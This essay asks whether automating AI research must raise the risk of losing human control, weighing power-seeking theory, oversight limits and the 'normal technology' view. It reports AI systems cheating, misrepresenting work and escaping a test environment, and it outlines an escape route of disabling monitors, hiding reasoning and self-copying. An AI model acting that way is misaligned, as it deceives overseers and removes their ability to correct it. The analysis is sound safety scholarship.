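# Whether gains in AI research capability must raise the risk of losing human control

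## The question and its terms

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the engineering and scientific work of developing AI, with people doing a shrinking share of it. The work includes writing training code, monitoring training runs for faults, devising experiments and deciding which ideas deserve more computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies that build the most advanced models already give much of this work to their own systems. If those systems keep improving, they could bring forward medical cures and other technologies by years, but many researchers fear that they could also raise the chance of people losing control of AI. The question is whether gains in AI research capability must raise that risk.

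*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, quotes I. J. Good, a contemporary of Alan Turing, who predicted in 1964 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow once someone had built a machine smarter than people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that in turn build better ones, might lead to such an explosion. This process has not happened in full. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says it is "not inevitable" but possible sooner than most institutions are ready for, and that it might increase the risk of losing control.

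### How much of the work AI does

Toner and colleagues divide AI research work between two kinds of staff. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and gather data. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and choose which ideas to pursue. AI has progressed furthest on the engineers' tasks.

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counted lines of code, which don't measure its quality. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

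The share of tasks that AI carries out is closer to what most people mean by automation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes such a measure, with a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Chan and colleagues report that about 26% of the company's research work had reached that level by August 2026, up from 1% in March, and that none had reached the highest level. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude examined how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded them. If the grader is lenient, the reported shares are too high, but it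 would have to become more lenient over time to produce the rise.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures success instead of share. It covers the company's agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions over many steps to reach a goal. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that in October 2026 these agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That figure is an average across different kinds of task, and the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks in inference coding, which means writing the software that runs finished models.

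All these figures bear on AI research capability, meaning how well AI systems can do the work of developing AI. The work left to people is mostly judgement. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled researchers at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them at choosing goals. Outsiders see only part of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the company's progress from the inside for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

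### What losing control means

There is no agreed definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, collected a range of definitions. In the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, loss of control means that advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by experts from many countries, also includes the lack of a way to regain control in its definition. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count any system behaving contrary to its instructions as a loss of control.

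Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Under the senators' wording, people therefore lose control all the time, and more AI labour would very likely make this more common. Under the Singapore wording, no loss of control has happened yet. The stricter sense, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it, is the one worth arguing about.

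Stix and colleagues prefer to describe loss of control in degrees, sorting cases by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
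- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, as with human extinction.

The boundaries are rough, and the researchers offer them as aids to intuition. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, would probably count as a deviation.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems work against the people meant to direct them, for instance by deceiving them or evading shutdown. In the passive form, the systems don't resist, but people stop exercising control because they have handed over decisions or no longer understand them well enough to object. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals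 and reliably achieve them. They therefore distinguish losing control of AI systems from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. A farmer who could command every machine on the farm but still couldn't reliably get food would lack control under this definition.

On this account, control also belongs to a particular person or group. The managers of an AI company might keep full control of their models while everyone else lost influence. The wider loss is usually called disempowerment, which means that people lose the ability to shape their future, whether AI seizes power or people hand it over step by step. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their scale because it is so uncertain. That choice is reasonable for officials planning for emergencies, but it means the scale does not cover a slow loss that involves no emergency.

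### The chain from research to loss of control

To get from better AI research to a loss of control of the active kind, six things have to happen:

1. AI labour yields more useful research, and not merely more code.
2. The extra research makes AI systems more capable sooner, in ways that go beyond AI research.
3. Some system becomes able to defeat the restraints around it, such as monitors, sealed-off computers and human checks.
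4. The system has a propensity to do so.
5. It has the access it needs: tools, credentials, money, permissions.
6. People fail to stop it.

More research may not make AI capability grow faster, because computing power may run short or new ideas may become harder to find. Researchers summarize part of this question with a number, the returns to research effort or *r*, which is above 1 if fully automated research would speed up and below 1 if it would slow down. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe also disagreed about which abilities would grow. Some found it self-evident that a system excellent at AI research would be good at much else, while others thought that each new field would require expensive data and slow trial and error. If the others are right, a company could fully automate its research and still have systems with little effect on the outside world,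 at least for a while, which would give governments time to respond.

Propensity is how often, and under what conditions, a system uses an ability it has. The standard worry is misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Stix and colleagues add "pure malfunctions", which could start a disaster without any unwanted aim and which they expect to occur occasionally even if alignment is solved. So even proof that a system has good aims would not reduce propensity to zero.

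Power, the ability to change the world, requires access as well as capability. Stix and colleagues advise developers to grant a system only the opportunities and permissions that its task requires. This is standard practice in computer security, but it is difficult to apply to AI research. Much of the work happens in internal deployment, the use of a system inside the company that built it, often before public release. An agent that does this work may need the company's code, a lot of computing power and some influence over the next model. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system with such influence could "poison" the development of its successors.

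Whether people can stop a system depends on oversight, which means that people, or tools they trust, check what AI systems do and can correct or halt them. Oversight can weaken even if capability doesn't grow, because people withdraw from work as AI systems take it over. According to Chan and colleagues, people then lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems. Anthropic is already seeing early signs of this. Claude produces code faster than people can review it, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. But each such step moves a check from a person to a model, and people then have to know whether that model is reliable.

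### A small calculation

For one system over one period, the last four links make a product:

risk = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(has access, if it tries) × P(nobody stops it, given all of that)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which makes the risk 0.4%. Now suppose a year of automated research raises the chance that the system can defeat its restraints from 10% to 40%. In the same year, better training halves the propensity to 10%, tighter permissions halve the chance of access to 25%, and better monitoring halves the chance that nobody stops the system to 20%. The risk falls by half, to 0.2%, even though capability rose a great deal, because 4 × ½ × ½ × ½ = ½.

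If the staff instead withdraw from the work, and the chance of nobody stopping the system doubles to 80% rather than halving, the risk becomes 0.8%, twice what it was at the start. More generally, if capability multiplies the first factor by *g*, the risk falls only if the product of the other three shrinks by a factor of more than *g*. The size of *g* is limited because no probability can exceed 1. Once a system is certain to be able to defeat its restraints, further gains in ability cannot raise the first factor, and the risk depends only on the other three.

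The formula also leaves out the number of agents. Companies run a great many, and if the risk from each one halves while the number running triples, the total risk still rises (assuming the individual risks are small and roughly independent).

The calculation's main omission is that its factors can't be changed independently. A more capable system is more useful, so a company has reason to give it more access. The system may also persuade people to grant it access, a possibility that Stix and colleagues ask developers to plan for. If capability grows quickly, developers have less time to notice a bad propensity and train it away. But greater capability may also lower some of the other factors. Capable systems can do safety research and monitor other systems, and where attack and defence are both digital, as in computer security, Chan and colleagues think the two could keep pace. Almost everyone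 in the dispute could accept the formula, but they disagree about what happens to the other factors when capability rises.

### Three readings of "necessarily"

Someone who says that gains in AI research capability *necessarily* raise the risk could mean that this is true by logic. A single coherent counterexample would refute that claim, and the calculation above supplies one. The definition of AI research capability does not include propensity, access or weak oversight, so capability can rise while the risk falls without contradiction. Refuting this reading does not show that such an outcome is likely.

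A more modest meaning is that the risk rises by default, meaning that if companies carry on as they do now, gains in capability will raise it unless someone takes special steps. The counterexample doesn't refute this claim, because it assumes three improvements without any reason to expect that someone will make them. Toner and colleagues come close to making the claim. They hold that human understanding and the time to react will both shrink as automation increases, and that competition will push companies to automate as fast as they can even if they dislike the effects. Judging whether this is right requires evidence about present models and companies.

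The remaining meaning is that the rise is unavoidable in practice, whatever developers do. A bad trend cannot establish this, because it only shows what happens while people keep doing what they have been doing. Establishing it would require a reason why the factors must move together, for example that any system good enough to do research unaided will also be good at fooling whoever checks it, or that every effective safeguard costs too much for a company in a race. The calculation cannot rule out such reasons, so this reading remains possible too. Toner and colleagues point out that human researchers could in principle oversee AI contributions closely, but in practice they already find it hard to understand fully what today's systems produce. Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society will escape a loss-of-control *threat* forever. They still recommend testing, limits on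 access and emergency plans to hold the danger in suspension, which would make little sense if they thought the loss itself unavoidable.

"Whatever developers do" could also mean whatever one developer does or whatever all of them do. Anthropic argues that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than several pausing together, since another company would take the lead. A measure that the industry could take together can be useless to a company acting alone. Calling the risk unavoidable in that case would be a little odd, though it might well feel unavoidable to people inside the company.

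The answer also depends on the baseline. Human researchers working alone would presumably also build very capable systems, only later. If so, automation adds to the risk chiefly by bringing those systems forward, leaving less time to prepare and fewer people who understand the work. Automation therefore looks worse when compared with today's risk than when compared with the risk of reaching the same capabilities slowly through human research. The second comparison is the fairer test of automation itself, but the first is closer to what people living through the change will care about.

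### Where five views cut the chain

Those who think gains in AI research capability must raise the risk of losing human control accept the whole chain of factors connecting the two. They add that greater capability also increases the later factors in the chain, so a safeguard that works on one generation of systems fails on the next.

On the view that capability is not power, a system may become extremely capable and still lack the resources, permissions and physical means to do much harm. People decide whether to give it that access.

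Others would direct the extra research at propensity and oversight without trying to limit the growth of capability. They place their hope in automated alignment research, which uses AI systems to do research on making AI systems safe. This research would have to stay ahead of the abilities it is meant to contain.

Developers may also be able to automate research without autonomous agents. A system that predicts the result of an experiment, or proposes the next one, need not pursue any goal over many steps. Its developers would try to keep the propensity from arising, and could withhold most of the access that an agent needs.

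According to the fifth view, people could lose control even if developers cut the propensity link completely. Every system could do as its users ask, and people could still hand over one task after another, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer take the work back.

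## The case that the link cannot be broken

The argument behind this view appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which describes a hypothetical machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good (1962) had already written about teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take.

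Good welcomed the prospect, and thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually drop this final condition. In Good's version, the link between capability and danger can be broken because the machine itself tells people how to control it. Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

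Later writers doubted that anyone could count on an AI to be docile. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied two theses that most later versions of the argument use. Gallow sets them out and tests them in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any intelligence could have any goal, so a more intelligent system need not have better goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with a wide range of goals have reasons to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Bostrom saw in these theses the outlines of an argument that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

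Eliezer Yudkowsky opened an earlier paper on the intelligence explosion with Good's paragraph, and he went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, identifies three premises that the book defends at length: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed. The reviewer finds that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for two other premises: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that lacks long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

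In 2026 the worry shifted from a hypothetical machine to companies' announced plans. Piper's *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) describes what OpenAI and Anthropic intend to automate. Lermen's *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) argues that automated research is dangerous in ways that human research isn't. Between them, these writers make four arguments, which concern different steps between better research and loss of control.

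### Shared skills

1. To do AI research unaided, a system must be able to plan long projects, write and debug code, work on secured computers and understand how developers train and test models.
2. A system trying to escape human control would use the same abilities.
3. So a company that makes its systems better at AI research also makes them better able to escape.

The first premise has good support among people in the field. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 described a path from coding to autonomous research. One researcher at a leading AI company thought that a model that was really good at coding would need only a little more work to be very good at AI research.

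To support the second premise, Lermen sketches how a failure could become permanent. A system first disables its oversight, perhaps by manipulating the models that monitor it, by leaving its sealed-off environment to edit the monitoring code, or by disguising its reasoning. Then it gets money, for instance by mining cryptocurrency, rents computers elsewhere and copies itself onto them. AI systems have already done something of each kind, though only separately. These steps draw on coding, computer security or knowledge of how AI systems work, all of which a good AI researcher also needs.

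The overlap is much smaller later in Lermen's scenario, when the system uses robots to secure its own electricity and has a laboratory make a dangerous virus. Lermen concedes that automating the supply chain for robots would take abilities that current models lack. Skill at AI research might therefore help a system escape its data centre but not survive once people start cutting the power.

Lermen gives two reasons to think that developers would find it hard to separate useful skills from dangerous ones. Anthropic's Mythos model is strong at both attacking and defending computer systems, because the two tasks require much the same knowledge. When researchers trained open-source models on chemistry answers from a leading model with safeguards, the open-source models also acquired dangerous chemistry skills.

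The argument is fairly strong, but its conclusion is only that a system *could* defeat its restraints. Bank security staff know a lot about robbing banks, and few of them do it. The people guarding an AI system can also use equally skilled models to watch it. Showing that shared skills raise the risk also requires a reason why the system would try to escape.

### Instrumental convergence

1. Whatever a system's goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more resources.
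2. A sufficiently capable system does what makes its goal more likely.
3. Developers can't yet ensure that a system's goals include leaving people in control.
4. So capable systems will tend to resist shutdown and gather resources, at people's expense if necessary.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of a finite set of states, actions that move an agent from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

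POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. Later rewards count for less, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. R(s) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the agent can't affect. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state with only one possible future, such as shutdown, then has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent futures has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

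A small example shows how the main proof works. An agent at a fork can turn left into permanent shutdown, or turn right and settle for good in either place A or place B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three endings. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward turns right in the other four. With 99 places to settle instead of two, shutdown would be the best ending in one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved the general result. If the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, then swapping the rewards turns every reward function that favours the smaller side into one that favours the larger. So among all the ways to assign a given set of rewards, at least as many favour the larger side as the smaller.

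In many environments where an agent can be switched off, then, most reward functions make it optimal to stay on and keep options open. The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely do so in complex environments.
- The world has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of it, and its options have the required symmetry.
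- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. "Most" therefore means most of the possible reward functions, which may be quite unlike the ones that engineers write.

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, and conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. But they write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower anyone else. Even within the model, seeking power isn't always optimal. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a case where the route to more options is a detour. That route has more power than the alternative, 3/4 against 2/3, but is optimal only a third of the time.

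Gallow's objection begins with the difference between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because they would have to give up too much and would probably fail. So even if resources are useful to almost any system, it doesn't follow that almost any system will pursue them.

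Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, however the acts differ, because for any desires that favour one act, there are equally likely opposite desires that favour the other. Gallow also lets the agent care about everything, including how it reaches an outcome, so no act can be ruled out in advance, even when there are many to choose from. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to disempower humanity. Many formal treatments, including the one by Turner and colleagues, start with agents that care about fewer things.

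Gallow does find some biases when the agent has more than two acts to choose from or makes a series of choices. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, keeping its present desires, and acts that allow more choices later. These biases can be modest. In one example with three acts, the agent picks the one that leaves least to chance about 38% of the time and the one that leaves most to chance about 29% of the time.

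The bias towards later choices resembles the result that Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying and the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing opens up more possible choices. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

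Gallow's objections seriously weaken the claim that catastrophe follows from the nature of rational agency. They do less to weaken the worry about automated research, because companies don't pick their agents' goals at random. Training an agent to do research probably makes it more likely to want to do research, which is somewhat reassuring (Gallow mentions this possibility but sets it aside). But an agent whose job is to improve a model has an ordinary reason to want more computing power, wider access and no interruptions, and this reason doesn't depend on a theorem about all possible goals. How strongly the agent would act on that reason, and whether training can teach it not to, are questions about actual systems, so experiments on present models bear on them more directly than either proof.

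### Speed and the removal of people

1. As AI systems speed up, human attention becomes the slowest part of research.
2. To get the full gain in speed, a company must therefore take people out of the work.
3. People who have left the work can no longer check it.
4. So gains in research speed come at the price of oversight.

Piper thinks automating AI development will mean faster progress and "necessarily less and less human oversight", because there isn't enough human attention to monitor all the agents that companies hope to run. Piper imagines a head of research who has barely finished reading an AI-written report on the next generation of models when another arrives.

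Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents would write about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 researchers could read. An agent on current hardware produces roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second while reasoning, so 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion a day. A thousand researchers who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through about 600 million words a week, or roughly 100 million a day. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio reaches about a million by September 2030.

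These figures assume that the agents are almost never idle and have enough computing power for both their experiments and their reasoning. But Lermen's point would hold even if the figures were off by a factor of a hundred. It's less clear how much oversight depends on reading everything. The director of a human laboratory also sees very little of what the staff think and type, and relies on results, samples and summaries.

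Spot checks by people are quite good at finding problems that recur often, but nearly useless against a rare, deliberate act. Suppose reviewers together read a random ten-thousandth of the output and recognise any sabotage they see. They have a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a single sabotaged passage. If an agent repeats the sabotage in 10,000 passages, they have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Once they can read only a millionth of the output, that chance falls to about 1%.

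Other AI systems could instead read everything and summarise it. Lermen objects that this requires a trustworthy AI overseer, which safety research is still trying to produce. Good's proviso is circular in the same way, because people would have to know that the machine was docile before they could rely on its advice about control. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully once the first few rounds of results turn out fine, as studies have found with other kinds of automation.

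It is unclear whether this argument applies to all automation or only to full automation. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) summarises the interviews in three phases. AI systems are first tools that speed up the work, then collaborators that make design decisions while people set the goals, and finally researchers that complete whole cycles alone. Removing human oversight improves results only in the last phase. By Anthropic's own measurements, none of its research was fully autonomous as of August 2026.

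Suppose a company's projects each take 100 days, 10 of which staff spend on checking. If AI did the other 90 days' work instantly, each project would take 10 days and every check would still happen. Staff could then spend all their time on checking, so the company could finish ten times as many projects with the same staff while checking each one as thoroughly as before. To go faster still, it would have to hire more checkers, make the checks more efficient or drop some of them.

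Removing people produces the last gains in speed but not the first large ones. Partial automation can still reduce oversight without anyone deciding to, because each piece of work gets less attention if output grows and the company doesn't move people into checking. A company can avoid this, but only by giving up some of the speed or savings. The interviewees expected companies to be reluctant to do so. One professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

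Faster progress may also leave people less time to study each new system before the next one arrives. Lermen illustrates this with the equation dC/dt = kC, in which AI research capability *C* improves at a rate proportional to its current level. But this gives exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, and Lermen accepts that progress is already roughly exponential. The time between generations would keep shrinking only if growth were faster than exponential, and that depends on the returns to research effort.

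### Inherited aims

1. Some AI system that does research will have aims its developers didn't intend, and they won't notice.
2. A system that builds its successor can influence the successor's aims.
3. A system with aims has reason to see that they persist.
4. So the successor will inherit the unintended aims, along with greater ability to protect them.

This argument applies only to automated research, since a misaligned chatbot has no comparable way to shape the next model. Piper writes that researchers expect models to make key decisions about their successors very soon, because the decisions are too complex for people to follow unaided. Companies can usually correct a bad model by going back to an earlier one, retraining it or pausing. Lermen fears that a strongly superhuman system with bad aims could block all three.

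Gallow gives the third premise some support, considering the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between outcomes A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. Because it may also care whether its desires change, there are three possible futures: keeping its desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, or changing them and getting A. If the agent's liking for each future is drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three, because it can then pick the better of two futures. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

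Even if Gallow is right about this, an agent that keeps its own desires won't necessarily pass them on to a successor, which is a different system. To do that, it would need a reliable method of instilling aims, which human developers don't have. A misaligned AI researcher could well face its own alignment problem. It might then prefer to slow the research down, because a more capable successor with different aims would threaten it too. That would still be a serious failure of control, but with less progress in AI research. Or the system might influence its successor by accident, through the data and tests it prepares, and the successor could end up with aims that neither people nor the first system chose.

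The same mechanism can also preserve good aims, because a system that has them and can instil aims reliably will build a successor that has them too. So the argument explains why an early mistake might last, and why the first systems that do most of the research are unusually important, but not why the mistake would happen. For that, its supporters have to rely on the first premise, and therefore on evidence that developers can't give systems the aims they intend or detect the failure afterwards.

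### What AI researchers believe

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 of the interviews, researchers raised the idea of a "meta risk", which makes every other AI risk worse by speeding up progress. In 17, they expressed the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only six researchers mentioned the concentration of power in whichever company or country automated AI research first.

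The same people had considerable doubts about the mechanism. Sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies. Interviewees attributed this partly to who chooses to work at such companies and partly to what employees see there, and the more sceptical ones added that companies with investors have reasons to exaggerate. The study is inconsistent about how many interviewees expected companies to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use, a point that matters for outside oversight. The abstract gives 17 of 25, but the results give half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question.

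The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, which may have favoured people already worried about the subject. One person identified the themes, with no second reader, and Claude sorted the interviewees' positions for the study's charts. The interviews are still good evidence that concern about automated research is common among people who do AI research. But the count of 20 measures how serious they think the risk is, and someone can call a risk severe and urgent while believing the right precautions would prevent it.

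### Which "necessarily" the arguments reach

None of the four arguments shows that the risk must rise as a matter of logic, because each has at least one premise about how systems or companies will behave. One forum post, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, attempts a proof from definitions. It defines intelligence as whatever enables a person or system to choose what happens, even against active opposition. On that definition, building something more intelligent than all people means giving up control over it. Better AI research yields systems that are better at tasks like writing code and running experiments, but the definition doesn't show that those systems could also prevail over everyone who opposed them.

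If the arguments succeed, they show that the risk rises by default, and they are strongest in combination. Research skill makes a system able to escape, its goals may give it a reason to, and a company in a hurry has fewer people watching. Successors that inherited its aims would then make the failure hard to reverse. But if systems have no tendency to escape, the risk of losing control to them in the active sense is close to zero, apart from malfunctions, even if they are highly skilled and few people are watching. The case depends most on the claim that training will leave systems with dangerous aims, and the arguments about instrumental convergence support that claim only modestly.

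An argument that the rise is unavoidable in practice also needs the premise that no safeguard can keep up. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest, with their claim that all existing plans are doomed. If they are right, companies shouldn't go ahead until someone has a better plan, but it doesn't follow that every future plan will fail. Piper too thinks that the outcome can change if "humanity comes together to change course". The more pessimistic conclusion also requires that companies racing each other won't stop long enough to find a better plan, or won't pay for it if they find one.

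## The case that capability is not power

Some writers accept that AI will keep getting more capable but deny that people must lose control of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, took this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can keep control of, and that it will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

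Proponents of this view think the word "intelligence" has caused confusion because it is used for both capability and power (the ability to change one's environment). Modern people have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, which comes from their knowledge and tools.

A diagram in the essay divides the route to losing control into two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. On what Narayanan and Kapoor call the superintelligence view, people probably can't block the first step, so safety depends entirely on alignment, which means training systems not to act against people once they have power. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is unreliable, but that people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. In terms of the earlier calculation, they would mostly leave capability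 and propensity alone and try to reduce access and the chance that nobody stops the system.

The distinction is sound, and it supports the earlier conclusion that gains in capability don't logically have to raise the risk of losing control. But it doesn't show that people will actually withhold power from capable systems. A talented new employee also starts with little authority, but usually gains more because their talent makes it useful to give them more.

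### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external", so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan uses medicine as an example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published in the newsletter. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, however quickly someone comes up with the drug.

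Organisations also change slowly. When electricity arrived, factory owners put electric generators where their steam engines had been and gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners had to rebuild their factories around the assembly line and find new ways to hire and train workers.

Where mistakes have serious consequences, slow adoption also works as a safety check. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such institutions to keep adopting AI slowly.

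Scott Alexander co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, in which automated research leads to superintelligence. In his reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he disputes that all these limits are external. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could let them learn only gradually on real roads. But a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so much of the delay may have come from how inefficiently the software learned, and a better design could shorten it. This reply is less convincing for medicine, where researchers have to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

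Alexander also argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures probably measure different things. Average adoption matters less for safety than for economics, because a few reckless users can cause a disaster in a technology's first year, even if it takes decades to raise productivity.

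In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker misusing AI can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They rely instead on resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that attacks do less damage. Hospitals and power grids, for instance, would get help to find flaws in their software before attackers do, and suppliers would screen orders for dangerous biological material. They admit that the US government has done little of this so far.

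### Self-improvement without superintelligence

Resilience might be enough to contain a person with a dangerous tool but not a system that had improved itself far beyond today's models. Alexander calls this the key disagreement. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and to end up so capable that claims about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

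Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed self-improvement in their essay. In the guide they say they don't expect it to produce superintelligence, because improving a system's design doesn't remove the bottlenecks outside it. They also think performance on many tasks has a ceiling. No system will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow until they swamp the forecast, and Narayanan believes a surprising number of tasks are like this. Better AI also makes people more capable, because they use it as a tool, so the contest is between AI acting alone and people using AI.

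In a talk, Narayanan distinguishes self-improving AI from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none of them implies another. The term "self-improvement" is also ambiguous. It could mean software that tries many small changes to a model and keeps those that work, which engineers have had for years. Or it could mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. In the near term, Narayanan expects self-improvement to help most with qualities that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency.

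Narayanan and Kapoor also object that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning. Alexander answers with a joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues (2017) use the same reasoning to conclude that no machine could be larger than a person. Size isn't a single quantity either, since a snake can be longer than a person and much thinner, but a jumbo jet is still larger than both. Alexander also isn't reassured by the prediction that automation will increase gradually, because growth can be smooth and still extremely fast.

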